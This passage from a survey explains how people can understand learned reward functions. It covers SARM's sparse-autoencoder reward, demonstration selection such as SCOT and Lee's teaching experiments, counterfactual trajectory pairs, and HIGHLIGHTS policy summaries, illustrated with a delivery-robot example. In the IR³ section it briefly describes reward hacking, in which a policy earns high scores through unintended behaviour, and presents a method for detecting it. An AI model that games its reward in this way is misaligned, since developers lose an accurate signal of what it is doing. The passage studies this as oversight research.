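Developers can avoid having to label features after training by making the reward depend on named features from the start. In multidimensional reward models, people rate responses for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, the network learns to predict each rating, and a weighted sum of the predictions gives the reward. Concept-bottleneck reward models work similarly. Because the names come from the training data, they are less likely to be wrong. But the ratings are expensive, and Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* that each predicted rating is still opaque. A reader can see that a response lost points for helpfulness, but not why.

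Their own model, SARM, gets its features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites each of a language model's internal vectors as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Given an internal vector x, it computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)) and x̂ = W_dec z + b.

The list z holds the strength of each feature. TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. The second step rebuilds the vector from the remaining features. Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vector b to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Since the autoencoder can use only a few features at a time, each one tends to stand for something fairly specific.

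Zhang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on vectors from the middle layer of Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, as it processed about a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. They used only the vector at the end of each sentence, because they wanted features that describe a whole passage and not a single word. They then removed the upper half of Llama, attached the first part of the autoencoder at the cut, and added a linear scoring head:

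r = Σ zᵢwᵢ.

In the last stage, they trained the lower layers and the weights wᵢ on about 80,000 human preferences while keeping the autoencoder fixed. The training objective has the same form as REVEALE's formula for ranked trajectories, with response scores in place of route totals.

The result is a linear reward whose features come from the network. Each score is exactly the sum of the contributions zᵢwᵢ, and inactive features contribute nothing. For example, feature 17289, which GPT-4o described as harmful actions and advice, has a weight of −0.000877. Feature 58353, described as calculations and programming, has a weight of +0.000801. If a response activated the first at 100 and the second at 50, they would contribute −0.088 and +0.040. The weights are almost the same size, so the feature with the higher activation usually contributes more.

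The version of SARM made from the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests whether reward models recognise better responses. This was the highest score of the models compared, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 72.3. The closest comparison is probably Skywork's conventional reward model, which also starts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama and scored 71.8. About two thirds of SARM's lead over Skywork's model came from one of the six categories, and SARM scored lower than Skywork's model on factuality and safety. Two smaller versions of SARM scored 62.5 and 64.2, but the comparison included no conventional open models of that size, so it doesn't show how the named features affect scores in smaller models.

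Starting the autoencoder from random weights instead of trained ones lowered the main score to 68.4, and training it on every token instead of on sentence endings gave 71.5. The autoencoder's features therefore help the model predict preferences, but these scores are not evidence that people can interpret the features. The last training stage changes the layers that feed the autoencoder, and that stage's objective does not keep each feature's meaning clear.

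After this stage, Zhang and colleagues ran the finished model on a separate preference dataset, collected passages that activated each feature, and had GPT-4o describe what the passages had in common. Some of the example passages in the main text fit these descriptions poorly. The passages for "ethical considerations" include a stock closing line that invites further questions. Those for "derogatory and offensive" include a mild joke about three men in a bar and advice to live frugally and use aliases. GPT-4o nevertheless described both features as following consistent patterns. A stricter check would be to give someone only the description and ask them to predict which new passages activate the feature.

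The link from feature to score is much firmer, since the score is a sum of feature contributions. To show this, Zhang and colleagues found the feature most strongly associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. On RewardBench 2, the scores of preferred responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while other scores hardly changed. Some of this result follows from arithmetic, because a new weight can't affect responses in which the feature is inactive. The experiment also gives evidence that the feature is active mainly in the intended responses, though it tests only one feature out of tens of thousands.

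SARM poses a different problem for people because its explanations are long. The larger Llama's internal vectors have 4,096 entries, so the settings Zhang and colleagues chose give 65,536 features, of which up to 192 are active in any one response. That is far too many for a person to weigh up, so a display would have to pick a subset. But the largest contributions might be common to every response to a prompt, just as all three of the robot's routes earn the delivery reward. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether SARM's explanations help people predict or correct its scores.

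### Testing whether a feature causes the score

Work from 2026 continues in this direction. *IR³* (2026) describes a method for finding reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores through behaviour that the developers did not want. It first infers a reward function by a form of inverse reinforcement learning, then fits a sparse autoencoder to the vector h that enters the linear head. If h is approximately Σ fᵢdᵢ, where fᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ is its direction, the score is approximately

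w · h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w · dᵢ).

Each term is one line of what the paper calls a scorecard. Unlike SARM's sum, this one is approximate, because the autoencoder does not rebuild h perfectly. Only the part of an error along w changes the score. If w has length 5, an error of length 1 in that direction shifts the score by 5 points. *IR³* therefore adds a term to the training loss for errors along w.

*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) starts from a reward signal and ranks features by how much their average activation differs between classes of example. It interprets two of them by the tokens that activate them most. One responds to mathematical symbols. The other responds to procedural words such as "formula" and "remember" but also to common function words, so the paper calls its interpretation suggestive. It does not claim that either feature causes reasoning.

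*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) explains why such caution is generally needed. Researchers usually find features by observing which ones accompany a behaviour, then use them to change that behaviour, but a feature with a stronger association does not necessarily have a larger effect. The paper is about language models in general, but the point applies equally to rewards. In the neighbourhood where people stand only at bus stops, bus stops perfectly predict the delivery robot's low scores, but removing a bus stop without moving the people would not change those scores.

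The effect also depends on what one changes. Zhang and colleagues changed a weight in the scoring head, which shows how the model adds up its features. Revel and colleagues changed the text, which is closer to training, where a policy alters its responses to raise the score. A feature could pass the first test and fail the second if its description were wrong. For feature 17289, a tester could remove only the harmful advice from a response. If the description is right, the feature's activation should fall to about zero, and its negative contribution to the score should disappear.

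## Choosing trajectories that reveal the reward

A designer who has no good way to name or group a reward's features can show people trajectories instead. Some trajectories reveal far more about the weights than others, so researchers have developed several ways to choose which ones to show.

### What a single route implies

Suppose a resident knows which features the delivery robot's reward includes, but not their weights. The penalty is s for each step, l for each lawn cell and p for each cell next to a person. All three routes earn the same reward for the delivery, so they differ only in their total penalties, which are 6s + 3l for route A, 10s for route B and 6s + 2p for route C.

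If the resident learns that B is the best route, it follows that B costs no more than either alternative:

10s ≤ 6s + 3l, so 3l ≥ 4s

10s ≤ 6s + 2p, so p ≥ 2s

Ines's weights, with 2 for steps and 1 for lawn, fail the first inequality because 3 is less than 8. Omar's weights, with 1 for steps, 6 for lawn and 4 for people, pass both, so watching the robot take the pavement would not correct him. Showing C as the worst route adds the inequality 6s + 2p ≥ 6s + 3l, or 2p ≥ 3l. Omar's weights fail this one, since 8 is less than 18. The resident now knows that the penalty for a person is at least one and a half times the penalty for a lawn cell.

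For any linear reward, the general form is

w · (μ(best) − μ(other)) ≥ 0,

where μ is the list of feature totals for a trajectory. This is the basic inference in inverse reinforcement learning. Each inequality rules out all the weights on one side of a plane. The weights that survive all the inequalities form a region, and a smaller region means a more informative set of demonstrations. The region never shrinks to a single point, if only because doubling every weight leaves the robot's choices unchanged.

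How much a demonstration reveals depends on the environment. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car on an empty motorway. The car stays in its lane at the speed limit regardless of how it trades efficiency against distance from other cars, so a passenger learns nothing about that trade-off. The delivery robot reveals more when roadworks lengthen the pavement route to 16 steps. It then crosses the lawn, which implies that 3l ≤ 10s and 3l ≤ 2p. This one demonstration sets an upper limit on the lawn penalty and corrects Omar without showing him a bad route.

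### Best, worst and legible routes

In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah chose the best and worst trajectories as a simple baseline for their planned experiment. The pair works well for the delivery robot because C is the worst of only three routes. But on an open map with a time limit and people sitting on the lawn, the worst trajectory would be to wander among them, since each such cell carries a penalty of 1 + 2 + 6 = 9. A viewer could tell that something about those cells was bad, but not whether it was the grass or the people. The worst trajectory also needs a label, because a viewer who mistook it for normal behaviour would learn the opposite of the reward.

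Sanneman and Shah also mention legible trajectories, which Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa defined in 2013 as those that let an observer confidently infer the robot's goal. For example, if two doors stand side by side, a robot can make its destination clear by veering towards it early. Revealing the goal is a different aim from revealing the reward weights, and the two can conflict. If the early turn adds two steps on empty pavement, a viewer who assumes that the robot always takes the best available route would conclude that steps carry no penalty, or that the direct path contained something to avoid.

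### The fewest demonstrations that fix the weights

Machine teaching looks for the smallest set of examples that leads a learner to the right answer, given a model of how the learner draws conclusions from examples. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, applied this to tasks that involve a series of decisions. Their algorithm chooses the demonstrations that remove the most uncertainty about the reward, and they tested it on navigation tasks. They also turned it into instructions for human teachers and found in a user study that the instructions were useful.

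Brown and Niekum's *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) replaces the measurement of uncertainty with a covering problem, which is easier to solve when there are many features. Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), collects the inequalities from every available demonstration and discards any that follow from the others. It then repeatedly picks the demonstration that covers the most remaining inequalities, until all are covered.

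The delivery robot's designer might have three maps to choose from:

| Map | Robot's route | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | B (pavement) | 3l ≥ 4s and p ≥ 2s |
| Roadworks, pavement route takes 16 steps | A (lawn) | 3l ≤ 10s and 2p ≥ 3l |
| Lawn fenced off, pavement route takes 20 steps | C (past people) | p ≤ 7s |

The inequality p ≥ 2s is redundant, because 2p ≥ 3l and 3l ≥ 4s already imply it. The roadworks map covers two of the remaining four inequalities, so SCOT picks it first. The other two maps cover one each, so SCOT must pick both as well. With the step penalty at 1, a perfect reasoner who saw all three demonstrations would put the lawn penalty between 1.33 and 3.33, and the penalty for people between 1.5 times the lawn penalty and 7. The true values are 2 and 6. Maps with other detour lengths would narrow these ranges. The demonstrations don't reveal the value of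 a delivery, because the robot delivers every time.

The algorithm always finishes when the number of states is finite. With continuous states, the designer has to sample demonstrations and cover the inequalities they produce. Brown and Niekum give SCOT the same 1 − 1/e guarantee that Ribeiro and colleagues relied on for choosing explanations, also based on submodularity. In its usual form, that guarantee limits how much coverage a fixed number of greedy choices can lose. To cover every inequality, the greedy method can need more demonstrations than the minimum, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of inequalities.

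A more serious problem for explanation is that SCOT assumes a learner that checks each demonstration against every alternative and detects even the smallest difference in reward. Such a learner needs only a few examples, and the best ones for it are often choices between paths with nearly equal rewards. In the fenced-off map, the robot walks past people, for a penalty of 18, to avoid a detour with a penalty of 20. A person watching might conclude only that passing people carries little penalty.

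### Viewers who infer approximately

Huang and colleagues modelled a less exact viewer. Theirs starts with a set of candidate weights θ and updates their probabilities after each demonstration ξ:

P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) · P(ξ₁ | θ) · … · P(ξₙ | θ).

For an exact viewer, P(ξ | θ) is 1 if ξ is the best trajectory under θ, and 0 otherwise. Huang and colleagues relaxed this in two ways. A viewer with a tolerance τ rejects θ only if the demonstration is further than τ from the best trajectory under θ. A probabilistic viewer multiplies the probability of θ by e^(−λd), so it never rejects θ completely. Here d is the distance and λ sets how quickly the probability falls as d grows. They measured distance by the difference in reward, by the average gap between the two paths, or by whether the trajectories followed the same broad strategy, such as merging ahead of another car or behind it.

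The choice of viewer affects which map the robot should use. Suppose the resident is considering a lawn penalty of 1, with the other two penalties correct, so that route A loses 9 points and route B loses 10. An exact viewer who sees B as the best route rules out this candidate, but a viewer who tolerates a difference of 1 point keeps it. If route B, the pavement route, took 11 steps, the robot would still prefer it, because it would lose 11 points under the correct penalties and the lawn route would lose 12. Under the candidate penalties, B would then be 2 points worse than A, so the tolerant viewer would also rule out the candidate.

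Huang and colleagues tested these models with a simulated car whose reward had five features: distance to another car, acceleration, change of speed, turning and progress towards a goal. An algorithm chose from 21,216 traffic situations, each time adding the one that most increased the modelled viewer's belief in the true feature weights. It stopped after ten examples, or earlier if no further example helped. In each of six new situations, participants then picked which of four trajectories best matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The rating counted in their favour if they were right and against them if wrong.

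The algorithm that assumed an exact viewer showed only one example, which was enough in theory because every candidate reward produced at least a slightly different trajectory in that situation. Among the 161 participants in the analysis, those who saw this example scored significantly lower (p = 0.025) than those whose examples came from the best approximate model, which used a tolerance and the gap between paths. But most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one, and the researchers chose the best model after seeing the scores of all five, so the p-value overstates the evidence. Showing more examples did not explain the difference in scores, since the number of examples had almost no correlation with performance (r = 0.03).

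In a second comparison, another 28 people saw eight randomly chosen situations, as if they had just watched the car drive. Examples chosen with the best approximate model worked better than these random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Examples chosen with the exact model seemed to work worse than random ones.

Participants' mistakes suggested a reason. Those who had seen the car use one strategy in a type of situation, but never the opposite one, tended to assume that it always used the first. They did worse on the opposite strategy than people who had seen neither. Similarly, a resident who has only seen the delivery robot on the pavement might expect it to take the pavement however long the detour. Huang and colleagues therefore made the algorithm add examples until they covered every strategy. With this change, the best approximate model beat the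 random examples (p = 0.049), but random examples that covered every strategy did not reliably do so (p = 0.159).

The advantage is slim, and Huang and colleagues note that they did not correct it for the number of comparisons they made. The six tests, one for each strategy, came from the same types of situation as the added examples. Participants could have done well by remembering what the car did in a similar scene, without working out its weights. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may partly learn the behaviour directly. That may be enough to predict a car's next manoeuvre.

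### Teaching in steps

Lee's (2024) thesis, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, builds on SCOT and tests it more directly with people. It grew out of work he began publishing with Henny Admoni and Reid Simmons in 2021. Lee scales every list of weights to length 1, so with three features the possible rewards form the surface of a sphere. Each demonstration rules out part of this surface, and a smaller remaining area means the demonstration was more informative.

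In Lee's first experiment, 54 people watched two or three demonstrations in each of three small grid games and then drew the agent's best route on new maps. In one game, a delivery robot avoided mud if the detour was short enough. In another, an agent could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for its later steps. Lee disguised the objects as plain shapes so that people couldn't guess the weights from experience. People who saw SCOT's demonstrations drew the best route 61% of the time, compared with 65% for moderately informative demonstrations and 67% for the least informative. These differences were not significant. But people found demonstrations less informative the more information they contained in theory.

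Lee proposed scaffolding, an education term for support that helps a learner do something currently too hard. He showed easy demonstrations first and SCOT's last. In a second experiment, with 108 people and five demonstrations per game, this order did no better overall than the reverse order or than five highly informative demonstrations. On the hardest maps, people who saw only highly informative demonstrations did best, drawing 46% of routes correctly compared with 34% for the easy-to-hard sequence. This advantage came mainly from the skateboard game. People may be able to use difficult demonstrations when they get enough of them, but Lee suggests they may instead have imitated demonstrations that happened to resemble the hardest tests.

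Lee's geometry predicted test difficulty much better than it predicted what people learned. When many different weights would produce the right route, a person doesn't need to know the weights precisely to draw it. Across both experiments, people drew 89% of the easy routes correctly, 68% of the medium ones and 36% of the hard ones.

His next method takes account of what the viewer currently expects. It samples weights that the viewer might believe, works out the route each would produce, and picks the demonstration that would rule out the most weights. After seeing the delivery robot take the pavement, one resident might think that a lawn cell carries a penalty of 4 and another that it carries a penalty of 2. On the roadworks map, the first resident expects the robot to stay on the pavement, for a total penalty of 16 instead of 18, and learns something when it crosses the lawn. The second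 already expected it to cross, so learns nothing new. Standard inverse reinforcement learning instead compares the demonstration with routes in which the robot changes one action and then resumes its best policy. This can produce routes that nobody would imagine, such as starting to go round a patch of mud and then walking through it.

In an analysis of 212 people, this method did no better overall than the earlier scaffolding. Performance on hard maps rose from 37% to 44%, but on easy maps it fell from 90% to 83%, and people reported more mental effort. Lee suspected that people were given new lessons before they had absorbed the earlier ones.

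The final version therefore tests people as it teaches. It models a person's beliefs with a particle filter, a set of possible weights, each with a probability. A demonstration lowers the probability of weights that contradict it without eliminating them, and the larger the disagreement, the larger the drop. After each lesson the person predicts a route. If they get it wrong, they see the correct route, then another demonstration aimed at the mistake, and then more tests until they succeed. Their answers also update the model of their beliefs.

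Lee compared this full feedback with a fixed sequence of demonstrations and with a version that gave tests and corrections but no extra teaching. Each group had 68 people, and all three saw the same median number of demonstrations and tests. On new maps, average regret was 0.24 with full feedback, 0.29 with tests and corrections only, and 0.42 with the fixed sequence. Full feedback reduced regret by 43% compared with the fixed sequence, which was significant (p = 0.027), though the reduction came mostly from the skateboard game. Lee found no significant difference when counting only whether routes were exactly right.

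Lee also gave participants a crossed test by asking them to estimate the weights. In every group and game, between 52% and 59% got all three signs right. Random guessing would succeed one time in eight, so people had learned something. But after a long lesson about three weights, nearly half still thought that the agent liked something it avoided, or the reverse. Feedback did not clearly help, since in the skateboard game the share was about the same with the full system as with the fixed sequence.

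Comments from the first two experiments are consistent with this mixed learning. Two people independently classified 47 of them. One judged that 25 described reasoning about weights and 7 described memorising or copying routes, while the other counted 27 and 9. Both found the rest unclear. The instructions had told participants which features mattered, and this probably encouraged them to think about weights. Viewers who also had to discover the features would face a harder problem, which neither Lee's methods nor Huang and colleagues' methods address.

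### Pairs of trajectories with their rewards

All these methods make the viewer infer rewards from choices. If the designer can compute the reward, they can print it next to each trajectory. For the delivery robot, seeing that routes B and A total 10 and 8 gives 3l − 4s = 2, an equation instead of an inequality. Routes B and C give 2p − 4s = 8. If the resident knows that the penalty for a step is 1, they can work out from these two equations that the penalty is 2 for a lawn cell and 6 for a cell next to a person.

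Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert use such pairs in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*. Each explanation shows part of a trajectory from a trained agent, an alternative that starts in the same state, and the average reward per state for each. The method works for neural rewards as well as linear ones. To choose the alternative, it scores candidates on six criteria taken from research on counterfactual explanations:

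| Criterion | What the method favours |
|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference in reward between the two trajectories |
| Proximity | Similar positions, actions and surroundings |
| Diversity | Pairs unlike those already shown |
| State importance | A starting state where the policy strongly prefers some actions |
| Realisticness | An alternative that itself earns a high reward |
| Sparsity | Short trajectories |

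The final score is a weighted sum. To find the best alternative, Wehner and colleagues adapt Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. They start a search from every state in the original trajectory. Each search tries possible next actions, including stopping, and completes each attempt with random actions. It scores the resulting pair of trajectories and uses the score to decide which actions to explore further. After ten attempts, it commits to the most promising action and repeats the process for the next one. A simpler method makes a few deviations from the original trajectory and then follows the agent's policy.

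Average rewards can mislead when routes differ in length. Over the whole delivery, route A averages 8/6 = 1.33 per step and route B averages 10/10 = 1, so route A looks better even though it earns less in total. The tree search avoids unequal lengths by cutting the original to match the alternative. But after six steps, route A has delivered the parcel and earned 8, while route B has earned −6 and is still on its way. These figures are correct for the reward so far, but they don't show which route the robot would choose, because that depends on rewards it has yet to collect.

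Wehner and colleagues tested the explanations on a neural network in place of a person. In the task, an agent rescues people and fights the fire in a burning building, represented as a grid. They learned a reward from 1,000 demonstrations, generated pairs to explain it, and trained the network on 800 of these pairs to predict the rewards of unseen trajectories. Pairs from the tree search gave the most accurate predictions, followed by those from the simpler method and then random pairs, but the correlation with the true rewards never exceeded 0.60. The tree search took about 15 seconds per explanation, compared with 5 for the simpler method.

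The network had advantages over a person. It received 46 hand-made features of each trajectory, such as average distance from an object, and 800 examples, more than most people would sit through. It could also easily compare many features at once, which may be why giving more weight to sparsity helped little. Validity mattered most, and this might also be true for people, since a large difference in reward is easier to notice. Wehner and colleagues say their results do not show whether the explanations help humans. They also studied only one learned reward in one environment.

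### Contrasting outputs of a language reward model

For a reward model that scores text, the equivalent of a trajectory is a response, and a contrast pair is two responses to the same prompt with their scores. Revel and colleagues produced such pairs by rewording responses, but they used them to estimate average effects and did not show them to people as explanations. The responses in a useful pair would differ in only one property, such as politeness. This is harder to achieve in text than on a grid, because making a reply more polite usually makes it longer too.

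In 2025, Christian and colleagues listed a reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring outputs, much as other methods show the best and worst routes. To keep the search manageable, they limited responses to a single token, which let them score every token in the model's vocabulary as an answer to a prompt. The scores come directly from the reward model, so the method doesn't need to assume that an agent plans well. But single-token answers can't show how the model weighs detail against brevity, or how it scores an argument. The highest-scoring outputs may also be a poor guide to what a trained system will write, since developers usually keep a policy close to its starting model.

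## Summarising a policy by its important states

The delivery robot has only three routes to choose from, so a few trajectories can show nearly everything it does. A robot that served a whole town would meet thousands of different situations, and a recording of any one trip would mostly show empty pavement. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. Viewers may stop paying attention before the car does anything informative.

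A policy summary consists of at most k short clips, where the designer chooses k. Each clip shows a fixed number of consecutive states and the actions the agent takes in them. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah suggest using policy summaries when there are too many states and actions for people to extrapolate from a few full trajectories.

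### Importance as a gap between Q-values

Amir and Amir's algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, treats a state as important if the wrong action there would lose a lot of reward:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a).

At the delivery robot's starting cell, the Q-values of the three first moves are 8, 10 and 2, so the importance is 10 − 2 = 8. One cell before the door, the best move has a Q-value of 19 and the worst, which adds two steps, has a Q-value of 17, so the importance is 2. With a budget of one clip, HIGHLIGHTS would show the starting cell.

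The algorithm chooses clips while it simulates the agent, so it doesn't have to store whole runs. It adds a state if the summary has room. Once the summary is full, it adds a state only if that state is more important than the least important one there, which it then drops. It also keeps the neighbouring states for context. Amir and Amir ran 50 simulations and kept five clips of 40 states, each ending ten states after the important one. After adding a clip, the algorithm ignored the next 50 states to prevent overlaps. A moderately important state can therefore block a more important one 20 steps later, even though the first state's clip has already ended.

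The most important states may also look alike. If the town robot's largest gaps all occur on one crowded street, that street could fill all five clips. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state only with the most similar state in the summary, and replaces that state if the new one is more important. A new clip of a crowded street can then replace a similar street clip, but not a clip of a lawn.

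Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three agents that played Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched summaries of two agents, with the scores hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned a bonus for choosing the better agent.

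In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips of a run, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The first clips were especially misleading when people compared the weakest agent with the strongest, perhaps because the strongest took more risks early on. In the second experiment, with 48 people, the odds were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the diverse version of the algorithm. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did reliably better than the original only for the two weakest agents, where its summary showed one of them being caught by a ghost.

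Participants' confidence did not always match their accuracy. In the first experiment, they chose better between the 400-game and 2,000-game agents with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers can't tell what a summary has left out. The study measured how well people judged the agents' skill. All three agents had the same reward function, so the study does not show whether people can infer an agent's reward from a summary.

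Saulières describes a framework for designing summaries that covers choosing the states, representing them so that people can understand them, and designing the display. Video works for a robot or a game, but *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers summaries unsuitable for tasks without a visual form, such as those of a personal assistant. Summaries for teams of agents need to show how the agents coordinate. In a study with 20 participants, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found that such summaries helped people answer questions about coordination, though participants rated them higher than the baseline only for completeness.

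### Critical states and entropy

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, offer two definitions of a state where the choice of action matters. The first uses only the policy. A state is critical if the entropy of the agent's choice there, which measures how random it is, falls below a threshold t:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s) < t.

The second uses Q-values, but subtracts the average instead of the minimum:

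maxₐ Q(s, a) − meanₐ Q(s, a) > t.

The table compares these measures for the delivery robot. It also includes a junction where three moves are equally good and the fourth leads past people. For the entropy column, the robot picks each move with a probability proportional to e^(Q/2), so it usually takes the best one.

| Place | Q-values | Best − worst | Best − mean | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
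| Start | 10, 8, 2 | 8 | 3.3 | 0.93 |
| One cell before the door | 19, 17, 17 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.41 |
| Junction with one bad move | 10, 10, 10, 2 | 8 | 2 | 1.63 |

All three measures rank the start above the cell before the door, but they rank the junction differently. HIGHLIGHTS rates it at least as important as the start, because a single bad move is enough to create a large gap. Entropy ranks it as the least critical of the three states, because the robot chooses almost at random among the good moves. Amir and Amir acknowledge that relying on the worst action is a weakness of HIGHLIGHTS, their measure, because an agent with many possible actions may never consider that one.

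The entropy definition can also fail. If the robot always takes its best move, its policy has zero entropy everywhere, so every state looks critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their agents with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which encourages an agent to act as randomly as it can without losing much reward. Even then, they found the Q-value definition more reliable, because quirks of the environment can let a policy raise its entropy. For example, if all steering commands beyond some limit have the same effect, the policy can vary them freely without changing what the car does.

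A list of critical states can show what an agent has misunderstood. If a self-driving car treats stopping at an empty crossing as essential, a passenger may decide not to ride in it. If the list omits pedestrians away from crossings, the passenger knows to be ready to take over when one appears. In a test with the video game Pong, 72 people saw handmade sets of critical states, most with one deliberate error. Trust fell clearly when the agent took a wrong action, but not reliably when the set left out a critical state or included an unnecessary one. People seem to notice a bad action much more easily than a missing state.

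Huang and colleagues then trained two motorway-driving policies, one for 10,000 rounds and the other for 3,000. The two crashed about equally often, but the second failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could handle. Each of 60 participants saw both policies through ten critical states, ten random states or a one-minute video, and then said how likely they would be to take control in various situations. Those who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy. The other two groups made no reliable distinction. People who saw critical states also tended to give the better policy higher trust ratings, but the difference was not significant.

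### How people fill in the rest

A summary covers a tiny share of an agent's states, so viewers have to work out the rest themselves. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, consider two ways of doing this. In imitation, the viewer expects the agent to do what it did in similar states. In reward inference, the viewer guesses what the agent wants and then plans as the agent would. Lage and colleagues look for the summary T of k state-action pairs that maximises

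ρ(π̂(T, M), π*).

Here M is the assumed way of extrapolating, π̂ is the policy a viewer would reconstruct with it, π* is the agent's true policy, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are. For imitation, a program links similar states in a network and spreads the known actions along the links. It chooses the examples that leave the fewest wrong predictions elsewhere. For reward inference, the SCOT algorithm selects teaching demonstrations by the inequalities they imply.

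In simulations, summaries generally worked best when the viewer extrapolated in the way the summary was designed for. On the grid questions that the researchers later gave to people, simulated viewers that extrapolated this way predicted 78% and 100% of actions correctly, while those that extrapolated differently predicted 11% and 22%.

The human study had 147 participants and two tasks. In one, an agent chose between combinations of two drugs for a simulated HIV patient, based on six disguised blood measurements. In the other, an agent moved on a grid of coloured tiles, where each colour had a different reward. Participants saw one summary, then predicted the agent's action in nine new states.

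| | HIV treatment | Coloured grid |
|---|---|---|
| Described imitation | 78% | 15% |
| Described reward inference | One person | 27% |
| Accuracy with imitation summary | 45% | 38% |
| Accuracy with reward-inference summary | 33% | 37% |
| Accuracy from guessing | 25% | 20% |

In the HIV task, the imitation summary worked significantly better, as one would expect if most people were imitating. In the grid task, the type of summary made no difference, but the 20 people who described inferring a reward predicted 66% of actions correctly, compared with 27% for the 11 who described imitation. Reward inference may have helped, though people who reason well about a new task may also be more likely to infer rewards. Many other descriptions were too vague to classify. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that it responded only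 to tile colour.

Lage and colleagues suggest that people may imitate more in unfamiliar settings. The HIV agent's environment was also hard to predict, so even a viewer who knew its reward would have struggled to work out the best drug.

### Comparing one policy with another

A summary could be shorter if it covered only how an agent differs from something the viewer already knows. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested this with written rules instead of clips. Participants first memorised how a character called Alice moved through a maze. She went up in one half and down in the other, and stayed still if an obstacle was in the way. Participants then used decision trees to predict another agent's moves. A complete tree gave an action for every position. A contrastive tree gave an action only where the agent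 differed from Alice, and marked the agent's other moves as the same as hers.

Each participant received both kinds of tree in small and large versions. The analysis excluded the 36 of 87 people who failed the practice questions. The remaining participants answered faster with the complete tree when both trees were large or when the complete tree was the smaller one. They also found small complete trees easier than contrastive trees of either size. Contrastive trees never did significantly better, even when they were about half the size of the complete trees. Accuracy did not differ reliably. Remembering Alice's rule and switching to it may have taken as much effort as the shorter tree saved.

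Contrast helped more in *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), where people judged whether an agent had improved. The agent moved around a grid with rewards of 4, 2 and −2 for three colours of ball, −3 for lava and −0.1 for each step. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and the system then proposed whichever of several pre-trained policies agreed best with the corrections. In three conditions, participants saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. Depending on the condition, they saw both policies on the board they had just corrected, on a random board, or on the board where the policies' scores differed most. A control group had no choice and saw only a notice that the agent had been updated.

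Among the 280 people in the analysis, those who saw the board with the largest difference were best at choosing the policy that did better on average over 18 boards. Their advantage came mostly from harmful updates, where they chose correctly in 72.7% of cases, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the board they had corrected. People who saw the corrected board were better at judging whether the agent had improved on that board, and felt the demonstration showed more clearly how their feedback had changed the agent. Overall satisfaction did not differ between the demonstrations.

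Comparing the delivery robot's routes could mislead a resident in the same way. Suppose an update changes the robot's lawn weight from −2 to −1. If roadworks have lengthened the pavement route to 16 steps, both versions cross the lawn, so a comparison on that map shows no change. On the original map, the old version takes the pavement and the new one crosses the lawn.

However, the system found the most revealing board by scoring both policies with the true reward. If it had access to that reward in practice, it could reject harmful updates without asking anyone. A practical version would have to find differences in behaviour without knowing which behaviour the person prefers. Methods for summarising the contrast between two agents can do this by finding states where the agents choose different actions. Earlier methods needed a fixed list of possible actions, so *Conveying Autonomous Robot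 Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) proposes a measure based on divergence instead.

### From the clips to the reward

In the HIV task, people predicted the agent's actions better than chance, but very few described its goal. Such predictions are useful as long as new situations resemble the clips.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested more directly whether summaries reveal agents' priorities. The researchers trained driving agents and Pac-Man agents with different rewards and asked people which of two things each agent prioritised, or whether it was indifferent. In Pac-Man, HIGHLIGHTS videos led to more correct answers than videos of frequently visited states. In the driving task, the type of video made no reliable difference. One driving agent earned 8 for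 speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Only 26% of viewers identified this order from HIGHLIGHTS videos, and 18% from videos of frequent states, so neither group did better than guessing among three answers. People who also saw bars showing how the Q-values split into reward components did better.

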